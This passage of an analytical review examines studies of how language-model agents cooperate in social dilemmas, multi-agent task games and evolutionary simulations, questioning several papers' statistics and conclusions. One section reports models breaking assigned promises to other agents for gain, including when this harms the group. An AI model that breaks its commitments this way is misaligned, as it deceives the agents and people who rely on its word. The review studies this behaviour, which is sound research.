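The data are thus compatible with a strong tendency for more capable models to do better, a strong tendency for them to do worse, and no tendency at all. With only eight models, a correlation would have had to exceed about 0.71 in either direction to be statistically significant. The researchers would have needed about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Even the wide interval may be too narrow, because it treats the models as independent and four of the eight come from OpenAI.

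The correlation also doesn't isolate the relationship between capability and willingness to help, because completing tasks takes competence too. Capability might make agents better at requesting and submitting but less willing to send, and the two effects could cancel out. Scores with automatic requests would be a better measure of willingness, though o3-mini's results show that they are still an imperfect one.

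The study does establish that a more capable model can do much worse than a less capable one from the same developer. The gap between o3 and o3-mini is far larger than the variation between runs. o3 also trails in other versions of the game, completing 15 tasks to o3-mini's 55 in ten rounds, 80 to 155 in thirty rounds, and 73 to 187 with twenty agents. But among Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Pro does much better than the smaller Flash. In a summary for general readers, Yadav and colleagues write that some of the most capable models were among the least helpful. That fits o3, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most helpful model in the study.

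The ranking of other models is less stable. DeepSeek-R1 completed 76% of what perfect play achieves in ten rounds, 46% in twenty and 68% in thirty. We see no obvious reason why a model would cooperate less and then more as the game gets longer, so its score in any one version is a poor guide to how cooperative it generally is.

Doubling the number of agents to twenty seems to have reduced most models' efficiency less than the study suggests. The study reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, fell from 99.8% to 73.2%, but these figures appear to come from different measures. The figures for ten agents are the share of ready tasks that the agents submitted, whereas those for twenty equal the number of completed tasks divided by 400, the theoretical total for that many agents. On the measure used for twenty agents, Gemini fell from 80.5% to 73.2% and o3-mini from 51.4% to 46.8%. DeepSeek-R1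 still did badly, falling from about 42% to 20%.

### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to the baseline game:

- The explicit protocol tells agents to request everything they need, send what others request, and submit as soon as they can.
- The sharing bonus pays the sender $1,000 for each piece it shares, a tenth of what a task earns.
- Hidden progress removes the other agents' revenues and the public system messages. It also removes the agent's record of its own earlier thoughts.

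They expected the protocol to help models that lacked competence and the bonus to help models unwilling to share. The table shows the change in completed tasks and the main weakness the decomposition had suggested.

| Model | Apparent weakness | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus | Hidden progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Sending | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | Sending | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
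| o3-mini | Sending | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Both | +78.0% | +46.8% | +26.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Both | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Requesting and submitting | +20.6% | +9.6% | +3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Requesting, mildly | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Requesting, mildly | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. We would expect this if o3's agents understood the game but gave too little weight to the group, since the bonus gives them a selfish reason to send. Even with the bonus, they reached about half of the ceiling.

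For the other models, the remedies don't match the diagnoses well. GPT-5-mini gained more from the protocol than from the bonus, even though it had scored 95.3% on competence. Yadav and colleagues describe it as limited by cooperation when they discuss the decomposition, but use it as an example of a competence problem when they discuss the protocol. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the clearest competence problem, but the protocol helped it only a little. o3-mini was supposedly unwilling to share, but the bonus helped it the least of the three remedies.

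Part of the difficulty is that the protocol addresses both kinds of failure. It gives agents instructions for getting their own work done and an explicit instruction to send what others request. A model that had interpreted "cooperate with the other agents" as allowing bargaining might take the new instruction to rule it out. The protocol's success with o3 and GPT-5-mini suggests that some of their apparent unwillingness came from how they interpreted a general instruction, and that a more specific one can remove part of it.

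Hidden progress had the most mixed results. GPT-4.1-mini more than doubled its output, but only from 12 tasks to 25. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%, which Yadav and colleagues attribute to the loss of useful signals about the group's progress. The drop may be due to chance, because the uncertainty ranges with and without the change overlap. The change also deletes the agent's earlier notes, so any effect could come from worse memory as easily as from less competition.

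*Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of newer models, also found that the effect of information differs between models. It varied how much agents in simulated markets learned about each other's preferences, values and costs. Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 benefited from full disclosure, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 achieved higher gains with coarser information. A revenue board provides a different kind of information, but the result is another reason not to assume that a change that helps one model will help its successor.

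Developers can also try training agents to share instead of changing the game around them. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) tested a method that rewards agents for how they share and use information. On the HiddenBench benchmark, all three trained models shared more of their private information and shared it earlier. Across the three models, the rate at which agents ignored their teammates' input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%, and the rate at which they went ahead without a clarification they needed fell from 36.4% to 32.0%. Even after training, the agents often failed to use what their teammates told them.

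## Agents told to serve their own interest: games with and without enforcement

Yadav and colleagues told their agents to help the group, and some models still did it badly. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues instead tell each agent to maximize its own points, then add rules that give a selfish agent a reason to cooperate. Recent models nearly always defect without these rules, but when the rules are in place, most recent models earn far more than GPT-4o, an older model that cooperates more often when it gains nothing from doing so.

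### Four dilemmas and four remedies

The six models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small Qwen3-30B-A3B, and Gemini 3 Flash in two versions, with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues ran every possible match-up three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. Two of the games are the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game from the first section. The other two are:

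- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. Undercutting a price of 5 pays, and so does undercutting a price of 4, until both sellers end up at 2.
- In the trust game, an investor who has already put $1 into a business decides whether to add $4. The business quadruples the money, and its owner either splits the total equally or keeps it all. Keeping it pays more, so an investor who foresees this adds nothing.

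The agents play each game once, and then again under each of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same agents keep playing, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** each agent meets new partners every round and sees their recent games. An extended version also shows how those partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** agents can let a mediator choose for them. Its rule is public and depends on how many agents delegate to it.
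- **Contracts:** agents can agree on payments to each other that depend on what each one does.

In the last two cases, the agents propose the mediators or contracts themselves and vote for one.

### Why a selfish agent should cooperate

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent can gain by cooperating if its partner plays grim trigger, the strategy from the first section that responds to a single defection by defecting in every later round. With an 80% chance of another round, cooperating throughout earns an average of 10 points, compared with 7 for defecting from the start.

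The same reasoning works for the other games. Let *d* be the chance of another round, *a* a player's payoff when everyone cooperates, *b* the most it can get by defecting once, and *e* its payoff when everyone defects. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation if

*d* ≥ (*b* − *a*)/(*b* − *e*).

| Game | Everyone cooperates (*a*) | Best single defection (*b*) | Everyone defects (*e*) | Lowest *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
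| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Trust game (owner) | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0.625 |
| Public goods | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |

All four thresholds are below 0.8. The agents see only the last three rounds, but three rounds of retaliation are enough to make defection unprofitable. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 point now and then loses an average of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points.

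Mediation and contracts can work in a single round. Suppose a mediator cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, you get 2 points by delegating and at most 1 by refusing. If the other player doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for you, as you would have done yourself. So you never do worse by delegating than by defecting.

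A contract can go further and make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Suppose each player who cooperates receives 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each gets 2. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 from the game and 2 from the contract, while the defector's 3 points fall to 1. Cooperating now always earns 2 points, and defecting always earns 1.

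Tewolde and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the game, self-interested players can reach that outcome's payoffs in equilibrium under mediation or contracts. The same holds under repetition and extended reputation if another round is likely enough. These equilibria rely only on threats that would be rational to carry out if the occasion arose.

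Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, since an agent that expects everyone else to defect and reject all contracts gains nothing by acting differently. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that players will find the better outcome, and only an experiment can show which equilibrium the models reach.

### How much each mechanism helped

The table rescales payoffs so that players earn 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The averages come from Tewolde and colleagues, and the columns for single games apply the same scale to their raw payoffs.

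| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, basic | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, extended | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

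The average effect of repetition hides a large difference between games. Repetition nearly solves the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma but recovers only about a third of the possible gain in the other two. In the public goods game, an agent that retaliates against one free-rider also hurts the third player. Only contracts work well in this game, perhaps because a payment can target only the agent that didn't contribute.

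Reputation worked worst, and the extra information in the extended version made it slightly less effective. In theory that information should help, because it lets an agent tell justified punishment from free-riding, which image scoring can't do. The agents were clearly not working out the best response to the rules they had read, since they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Reputation also worked better in the prisoner's dilemma when another round was less likely, although a shorter future should weaken the incentive to cooperate.

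### Unconditional and conditional cooperation

In one-shot play, the five newer models almost always defected, including the two that either have no special reasoning training or have reasoning switched off. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode about 80% of the time. The next table shows what each model earned on the same scale, averaged over the four games and all its opponents.

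| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation, basic | Reputation, extended | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
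| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

Without a mechanism, GPT-4o came last with a negative score because it cooperated and the others took advantage of it. It also came last under mediation and contracts, which make cooperation safe, but there it was because GPT-4o often failed to use them. For example, it didn't consistently delegate to the mediator, even when delegating was in its interest.

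The newer models are therefore less likely to cooperate unconditionally and more likely to cooperate when it benefits them. OpenAI's two models show the same pattern. GPT-4o scores 0.24 under mediation and 0.45 under contracts, while GPT-5.2 scores 0.76 and 0.83. GPT-4o is the most cooperative of the six models in one-shot games but the least cooperative under mediation, so the ranking depends on which setting a study uses.

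GPT-4o's cooperation in one-shot games may come from randomizing its actions rather than from goodwill. Tewolde and colleagues found cases where it recognized the dominant action but still submitted a mix of actions to "stay unpredictable". An agent that mixes its actions for this reason will cooperate about half the time in a two-action game, whatever it thinks of the other player.

This pattern doesn't hold in the reputation games, where Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earns the least and GPT-4o is in the middle. Another exception is Qwen3-30B, the cheapest model, which defects in one-shot play as reliably as the strongest ones, so defecting there doesn't require much capability. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text from reasoning models, which could spread the same habits to models that don't reason at length. Outside the reputation games,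 reasoning made little difference to Gemini, unlike in the earlier comparisons of reasoning and chat models.

Payoffs are also an imperfect measure of cooperation. Contracts let agents transfer points, so Gemini could earn more than it would have if everyone had simply cooperated. Claude's low score under contracts comes mostly from the public goods game, where its earnings varied enormously between runs and averaged less than it would have earned if everyone had defected. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, so its low score doesn't necessarily mean it failed to cooperate.

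Even the newer models sometimes fail to reach a cooperative outcome that would benefit them. In the stag hunt, two players do best if both hunt the stag, and neither gains by switching to easier prey as long as the other keeps hunting the stag. GPT-5.2 regularly had trouble choosing the stag, as did GPT-4o.

### Selection for higher payoffs

If users switch to models that earn more for them, the mix of models in use will change. Tewolde and colleagues simulate this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. If model *i* has share *x*ᵢ and earns *f*ᵢ against the current population, its next share is proportional to

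*x*ᵢ · exp(0.1 *f*ᵢ).

All six models start with equal shares, and the process runs for 1,000 steps. The models themselves don't learn or change.

Without a mechanism, selection lowered the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.02, as the agents that still cooperated died out. The average rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition, from 0.70 to 1.00 with mediation, and from 0.80 to nearly 1.00 with contracts. Tewolde and colleagues didn't run this test for reputation, because an agent's payoff under that mechanism depends on a sequence of partners rather than a single match-up.

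A simplified population shows why the direction reverses. Suppose a share *s* of agents use grim trigger in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the rest always defect, with *d* = 0.8. Two grim-trigger agents earn 10 points each. When a grim-trigger agent meets a defector, it earns 4 and the defector earns 7. Two defectors earn 5 each. The average payoffs are

- 4 + 6*s* for grim trigger
- 5 + 2*s* for always defecting.

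Grim trigger does better than defection when *s* is above one quarter, so selection makes it more common. Below one quarter, defection takes over. In the one-shot game, a cooperator earns 2*s* and a defector earns 1 + 2*s*, so defectors do better whatever the mix.

Selection favors cooperation only if enough of the starting population already reciprocates. The six models evidently met that condition, partly because they started in equal shares and most of them were good at using the mechanisms. A population that started with mostly GPT-4o might not have moved toward cooperation.

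### Selection in large anonymous groups

Selection for higher payoffs has the opposite effect under different conditions. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models wrote complete strategies before the game began. Each model described its strategy in words, then turned it into a Python program. The program played without calling the model again, so games with hundreds of agents took little compute to run.

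The models are Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half the strategies come from prompts that ask for a "Collective" attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half from prompts that ask for a "Selfish" one. The agents play one of three games for 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, the group doubles all contributions and splits them equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone gets 2 points if at least half the group contributes, and each agent that doesn't contribute keeps 1 extra point.
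- In the commons game, agents harvest a regrowing resource, either with restraint or intensively.

Willis and colleagues then simulate 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, each user compares results with one random other user and may copy that user's model and attitude. The probability of copying is

1/(1 + exp(−Δ)),

where Δ is the other user's payoff minus one's own, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. Users copy an equally successful peer half the time and the most successful possible peer about 73% of the time. A small mutation rate keeps every option available. The table shows averages at the end of 2,000 generations. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%).

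| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Commons | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In groups of 64, selfish users take over in all three games and welfare collapses. The collective risk game's slightly higher score of 23% is not a better result, because a group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores about 24%. Such a group avoids the worst possible outcome, which is to fall just one contributor short and waste the contributions.

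Several features of the larger simulation explain why its results differ from those of Tewolde and colleagues. In their repeated games, an agent sees what each partner did, whereas agents in the larger simulation learn only how many others cooperated, so they can't reward or punish anyone in particular. They also have no contracts, mediators or communication. Because the number of rounds is known in advance, there is no selfish reason to cooperate in the last one, and the selfish strategies almost always defect there.

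Group size has a separate effect on cooperation. A contributed point returns 0.5 points to its giver in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Large groups are also much more likely to contain a defector. If 5% of the population always defects, the chance that none of an agent's partners is a defector is 86% in a group of 4 and 4% in a group of 64. In large groups, a strategy that stops cooperating after any defection will therefore nearly always stop, while a more tolerant one lets free-riders profit.

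Willis and colleagues kept the anonymity, the known ending and the ban on communication the same for both group sizes, so the difference in results must come from group size. The public goods game does not in itself prevent cooperation, since selection under repetition raised the average payoff from 0.33 to almost 1 in Tewolde and colleagues' three-player version.

The two studies also differ in what selection can change. Every agent in the first study has the same selfish goal, so selection can only favor models that pursue it more effectively. In the second, users can also switch from a collective goal to a selfish one, and the goal strongly affects cooperation. Across all possible sequences of opponents' moves in a short four-player public goods game, Claude's collective strategies cooperated 68% of the time and its selfish ones 8%. The figures were 67% and 9% for GPT, and 39% and 14%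 for Gemini.

But a selfish prompt can still lead to a good outcome. Gemini's selfish strategies kept welfare fairly high in the public goods game even when no agent in the group had a collective prompt, apparently because they often cooperated in the first round. They also made up 41% of the final population in the small-group commons game, where welfare reached 91%.

The abstract of an earlier version, from February 2026, reportedly said that newer models produced worse outcomes than older ones when agents put their own gain first. The May version doesn't repeat this claim and couldn't test it, because its data cover only one small, recent model from each of three developers.

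### Promises that nobody enforces

Contracts help because the players can't back out of them. If a promise isn't enforced, defection is still the dominant action in a social dilemma, so a purely selfish agent would ignore the promise. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models played six one-shot games in groups of three to five and broke 56.6% of their promises.

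The researchers assigned these promises to the models. For each possible combination of announcements, they told the model what it and the others had announced and instructed it to maximize its final payout. This gave every model the same opportunities to deviate, but it also means the figure measures how often models abandon an assigned announcement when told to maximize their payout.

Some broken promises harm nobody. In one game, each player chooses an effort level from 0 to 5 and gets three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own. If you announced 5 and the lowest announcement among the others is 2, keeping your promise gives you −4, while lowering your effort to 2 gives you 2 without reducing anyone else's payoff. Models took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain by breaking a promise when doing so didn't harm the group, and 38.4% when it did.

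Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the models' explanations for 20,428 broken promises. Most showed little or no awareness that the model was breaking its word. However, the models were asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could have noticed that it was breaking a promise without mentioning it.

Two model families allow a comparison by size. The last two columns cover groups of three, and the final column gives missed gains as a share of all the model's decisions in that game.

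| Model | Promises broken, all games | Promises broken, public goods | Harmless gains missed, effort game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 83% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 83% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 50% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 83% | 33% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 0% | 81% |

The smallest model in each family broke the fewest promises, though GPT-5-mini broke slightly more than GPT-5. In the public goods game, an agent can announce a contribution of 0 to 5 tokens, so a model that always contributes nothing breaks its promise in five cases out of six, which explains the 83% figure. The three larger models seem to have played the dominant action whatever they had supposedly announced.

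Qwen3-30B kept every promise in the public goods game, which makes it look far more honest. But in the effort game, it could have gained by changing its promised effort, without harming anyone, in about 83% of decisions, and it kept its promise in nearly all of these (81% of all decisions). It may just have repeated the number in its prompt. In a game about whether to visit a crowded bar, it broke its promise in at least 75% of cases, which doesn't suggest a general commitment to keeping its word.

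Shi and colleagues expect that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too. They may be right, but a model that makes its own announcement could also avoid breaking a promise by announcing what it intends to do. If it planned to contribute nothing, it could say so, and the others would know not to count on it.

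## Twenty-five models compared across developers and generations

Most experiments on cooperation between language models test fewer than ten models, with one or two from each developer, so they can't show how cooperation changes across one developer's generations. In a single-author preprint, Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers, including several generations from OpenAI and Google. Cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's small models and rose across generations of Google's Flash models, so newer models weren't consistently more or less cooperative. Within a generation, the larger models usually cooperated more.

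### What the cooperation rate covers

The models played 51,906 trials of 38 games, including auctions and bargaining, coordination and trust games. A trial is one complete game, usually of ten rounds. The prompt lists the points for each outcome, the total number of rounds and both players' moves so far. The options have neutral labels such as J and F, which change from trial to trial. The sample prompt gives no objective, whereas Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximize its own points.

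Sixteen of the models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies. A fixed strategy is a simple program such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The nine other models, mostly larger, played only the fixed strategies, once for each combination of game and opponent. Each of these nine has 56 to 90 trials in the cooperation games, compared with 262 to 616 for the sixteen.

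The "cooperation rate" is the share of rounds in which a model chose the cooperative action, averaged over ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, a commons, a shared restaurant bill and a game about visiting a bar that may be crowded. One of the paper's charts labels it a prisoner's dilemma rate, but it covers all ten games.

In some of these games, players can score more with a lower cooperation rate. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 7 points, a lone cooperator gets 0, and two cooperators get 3 each. Two players who take turns defecting have a cooperation rate of only 50%, but they average 3.5 points each per round, more than they would get by always cooperating.

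### Similar skill, different cooperation

Cooperation rates varied widely, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites. Models differed fairly little in coordination (scores of 0.62 to 0.85) and strategic depth (0.54 to 0.90). The strategic depth scores come from games that require thinking about what others will think, such as guessing a fraction of the group's average guess.

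The preprint describes the range in cooperation as a 48-fold difference, but that ratio depends heavily on the very small lowest rate. If GPT-5 Nano had cooperated 3% of the time, the difference would have been 24-fold. The coefficient of variation, which divides the standard deviation by the average, is less sensitive to the lowest rate. It is 0.06 for coordination, 0.11 for strategic depth and about 0.5 for cooperation (calculated from the 25 published rates).

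So the models differ in cooperation far more than in the skills these games measure. But some of the coordination games can't show much difference in skill. In matching pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they don't, so two perfect players would match only half the time. Affonso also concludes that capability benchmarks can't predict cooperation, but the preprint doesn't compare cooperation rates with any benchmark scores.

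### Trends within each developer

The table groups models by size as well as developer, with older models first.

| Developer and line | Cooperation rates |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI, nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
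| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Haiku | Claude 4.5 39.8%, with thinking 39.3% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

The abstract reports that cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 Nano belongs to a smaller size class, so size could explain some of the fall. But cooperation also fell within both the mini and nano size classes.

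Switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini raises defection from 49.7% to 93.7%, which is less than double, and cuts cooperation to about an eighth. Affonso mistakenly warns that a company making this switch would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The factor of 33 is the drop in cooperation between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

The larger models don't follow the trends of the small ones. GPT-5.4 cooperated about as often as GPT-4o Mini and more than twice as often as GPT-5.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro, even as cooperation rose in the Flash line. These models all played the same fixed strategies, so different opponents can't explain the differences, but the samples are small. A change of 20 points between neighboring versions makes extrapolating to the next one very uncertain.

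### Reciprocity, and the gap between Haiku and Opus

Affonso also measured reciprocity by calculating how often each model cooperated right after its partner cooperated and right after its partner defected (its conditional cooperation rates). A large difference between the two rates means that the model reciprocates.

| Model | Average | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
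| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, Ministral 14B and Gemini 3.1 Pro have similar averages but treat their partners differently. Ministral cooperates about a quarter of the time with a partner that has just defected, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never does, so a free-rider could profit from Ministral.

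Affonso suggests that the Claude models forgive often enough to avoid getting stuck in mutual defection. That seems unlikely within ten rounds. If two players each cooperate 4.5% of the time after a defection, the chance that at least one of them cooperates in a given round is about 9%, so it would take eleven rounds on average for that to happen.

The conditional rates also help interpret the 30-point gap in cooperation between Haiku and Anthropic's larger models, which Affonso takes as a sign that cooperation grows with capacity. The larger models played only against fixed strategies, while Haiku also played against other language models, many of which rarely cooperated. As a result, 72% of Opus 4.6's responses followed a cooperative move by its opponent, compared with only 50% of Haiku's.

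Suppose that Haiku had met as much cooperation as Opus did and responded to it at its usual rates. It would have cooperated in

0.72 × 68.5% + 0.28 × 5.1% ≈ 51%

of the rounds after the first. Its actual figure for those rounds is 37%, and the figure for Opus is 68%. Different opponents could therefore account for a little under half of the gap. This may overcorrect, because some of the fixed strategies cooperated with Opus only because Opus cooperated with them. Either way, Opus responds to cooperation with cooperation more reliably than Haiku does.

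The same comparison can be made within other model generations. After a partner cooperated, GPT-4.1 Nano cooperated 35.0% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 62.9% and the full GPT-4.1 72.2%. GPT-5 Mini also reciprocated more often than GPT-5 Nano, at 10.5% compared with 2.1%. Among Google's Gemini 3 models, however, Flash reciprocated more often than the larger Pro, at 83.6% compared with 77.5%. Within a generation, larger models usually reciprocated more, which is the best evidence in the study that more capable models cooperate more. But GPT-5 Mini reciprocated far less than the older GPT-4.1 Nano, so differences between generations can outweigh the effect of size.

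Cooperation may also depend on what a model can infer about its partner. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analyzed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and also found large differences between the models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves when both partners' choices were correlated with their own in the same way. This suggests that the extra cooperation with similar players, described earlier, doesn't come from models favoring their own kind.

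### What happens when the end is known

If both players know that round ten is the last, a selfish player should defect in it, because the other player can no longer respond. If both expect this, nothing they do in round nine can change round ten, so they should defect in round nine too. The same argument applies to every earlier round, back to round one. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it predicts that selfish players who are sure of each other's selfishness will never cooperate.

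Without that certainty, defecting from the start can earn a player far fewer points than cooperating. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Against tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates in all ten rounds earns 30 points, one who defects only in the last round earns 32, and one who defects in every round earns 14.

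The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in three of the ten rounds.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

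Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about equally often in round nine, but in round ten Gemini stopped completely while Claude kept cooperating. This difference barely shows in an average. A player that cooperates for nine rounds and always defects in the tenth has the same 90% cooperation rate as one that defects by accident once every ten rounds. If Gemini 3 Pro had cooperated as often in round ten as in round nine, its overall rate would have risen by only about 5 points.

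Gemini's cooperation seems to depend on whether its partner can respond, which matters to anyone who relies on such an agent. GPT-5 Nano's play is harder to explain as good selfish reasoning, because constant defection earns less than half of the available payoff against tit-for-tat.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 41 of 72 final rounds (57%). People in similar games usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time by the end. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, noting that their explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But we would expect about the same figure if Opus had treated round ten like any other round. Given how often it usually cooperates after an opponent cooperates or defects, it would cooperate 57% of the time if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine, which is plausible for this mix of strategies.

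Opus may have understood that its partner could no longer retaliate and cooperated anyway, or it may not have considered this at all. Affonso acknowledges that the design can't distinguish between these explanations. The 38 games include the centipede game, which requires the same backward reasoning as two players take turns deciding whether to end the game. If Opus ended that game early but still cooperated in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, a disposition to cooperate would be the better explanation.

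### Asking for the whole strategy

A model's cooperation rate depends on its opponent's moves as well as its own strategy. To avoid this problem, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model what it would do in the first round and after every possible outcome of the previous round: mutual cooperation, mutual defection, being exploited and exploiting the other player. They asked about each situation 50 times. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B.

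All five models cooperated after mutual cooperation, and four always cooperated in the first round. They differed in how they responded to defection. GPT-4o played grim trigger, defecting after anything except mutual cooperation. Claude defected only when it had just been exploited. Llama cooperated in 13 of 50 trials even after being exploited.

Despite its cooperative results, Claude's strategy does not penalize a player that defects in every round. Claude cooperates in the first round, so the defector gets 5 points. Claude then defects, and the defector gets 1. After this mutual defection Claude cooperates again, and the cycle repeats. The defector averages 3 points per round, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation. It therefore gains nothing by defecting in an endless game, but if the game might end after any round, it scores slightly more on average than it would by cooperating,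 because the 5 points come first. This is why Pal and colleagues classify the strategy as a Nash equilibrium only when the game never ends.

They also varied the chance that the game would stop after each round, from 1% to 50%. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative in some situations as the chance rose, which is what theory predicts, but Claude and Llama didn't react. None of the five models adjusted sensibly in every test.

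The five models then played ten-round games against each other and themselves. When the prompt gave the exact length, every model except GPT-5 cooperated in all ten rounds. GPT-5 cooperated for nine and defected in the last. No model applied backward induction beyond the final round, and the other four missed a gain they could have had by defecting in that round, whatever the other player did.

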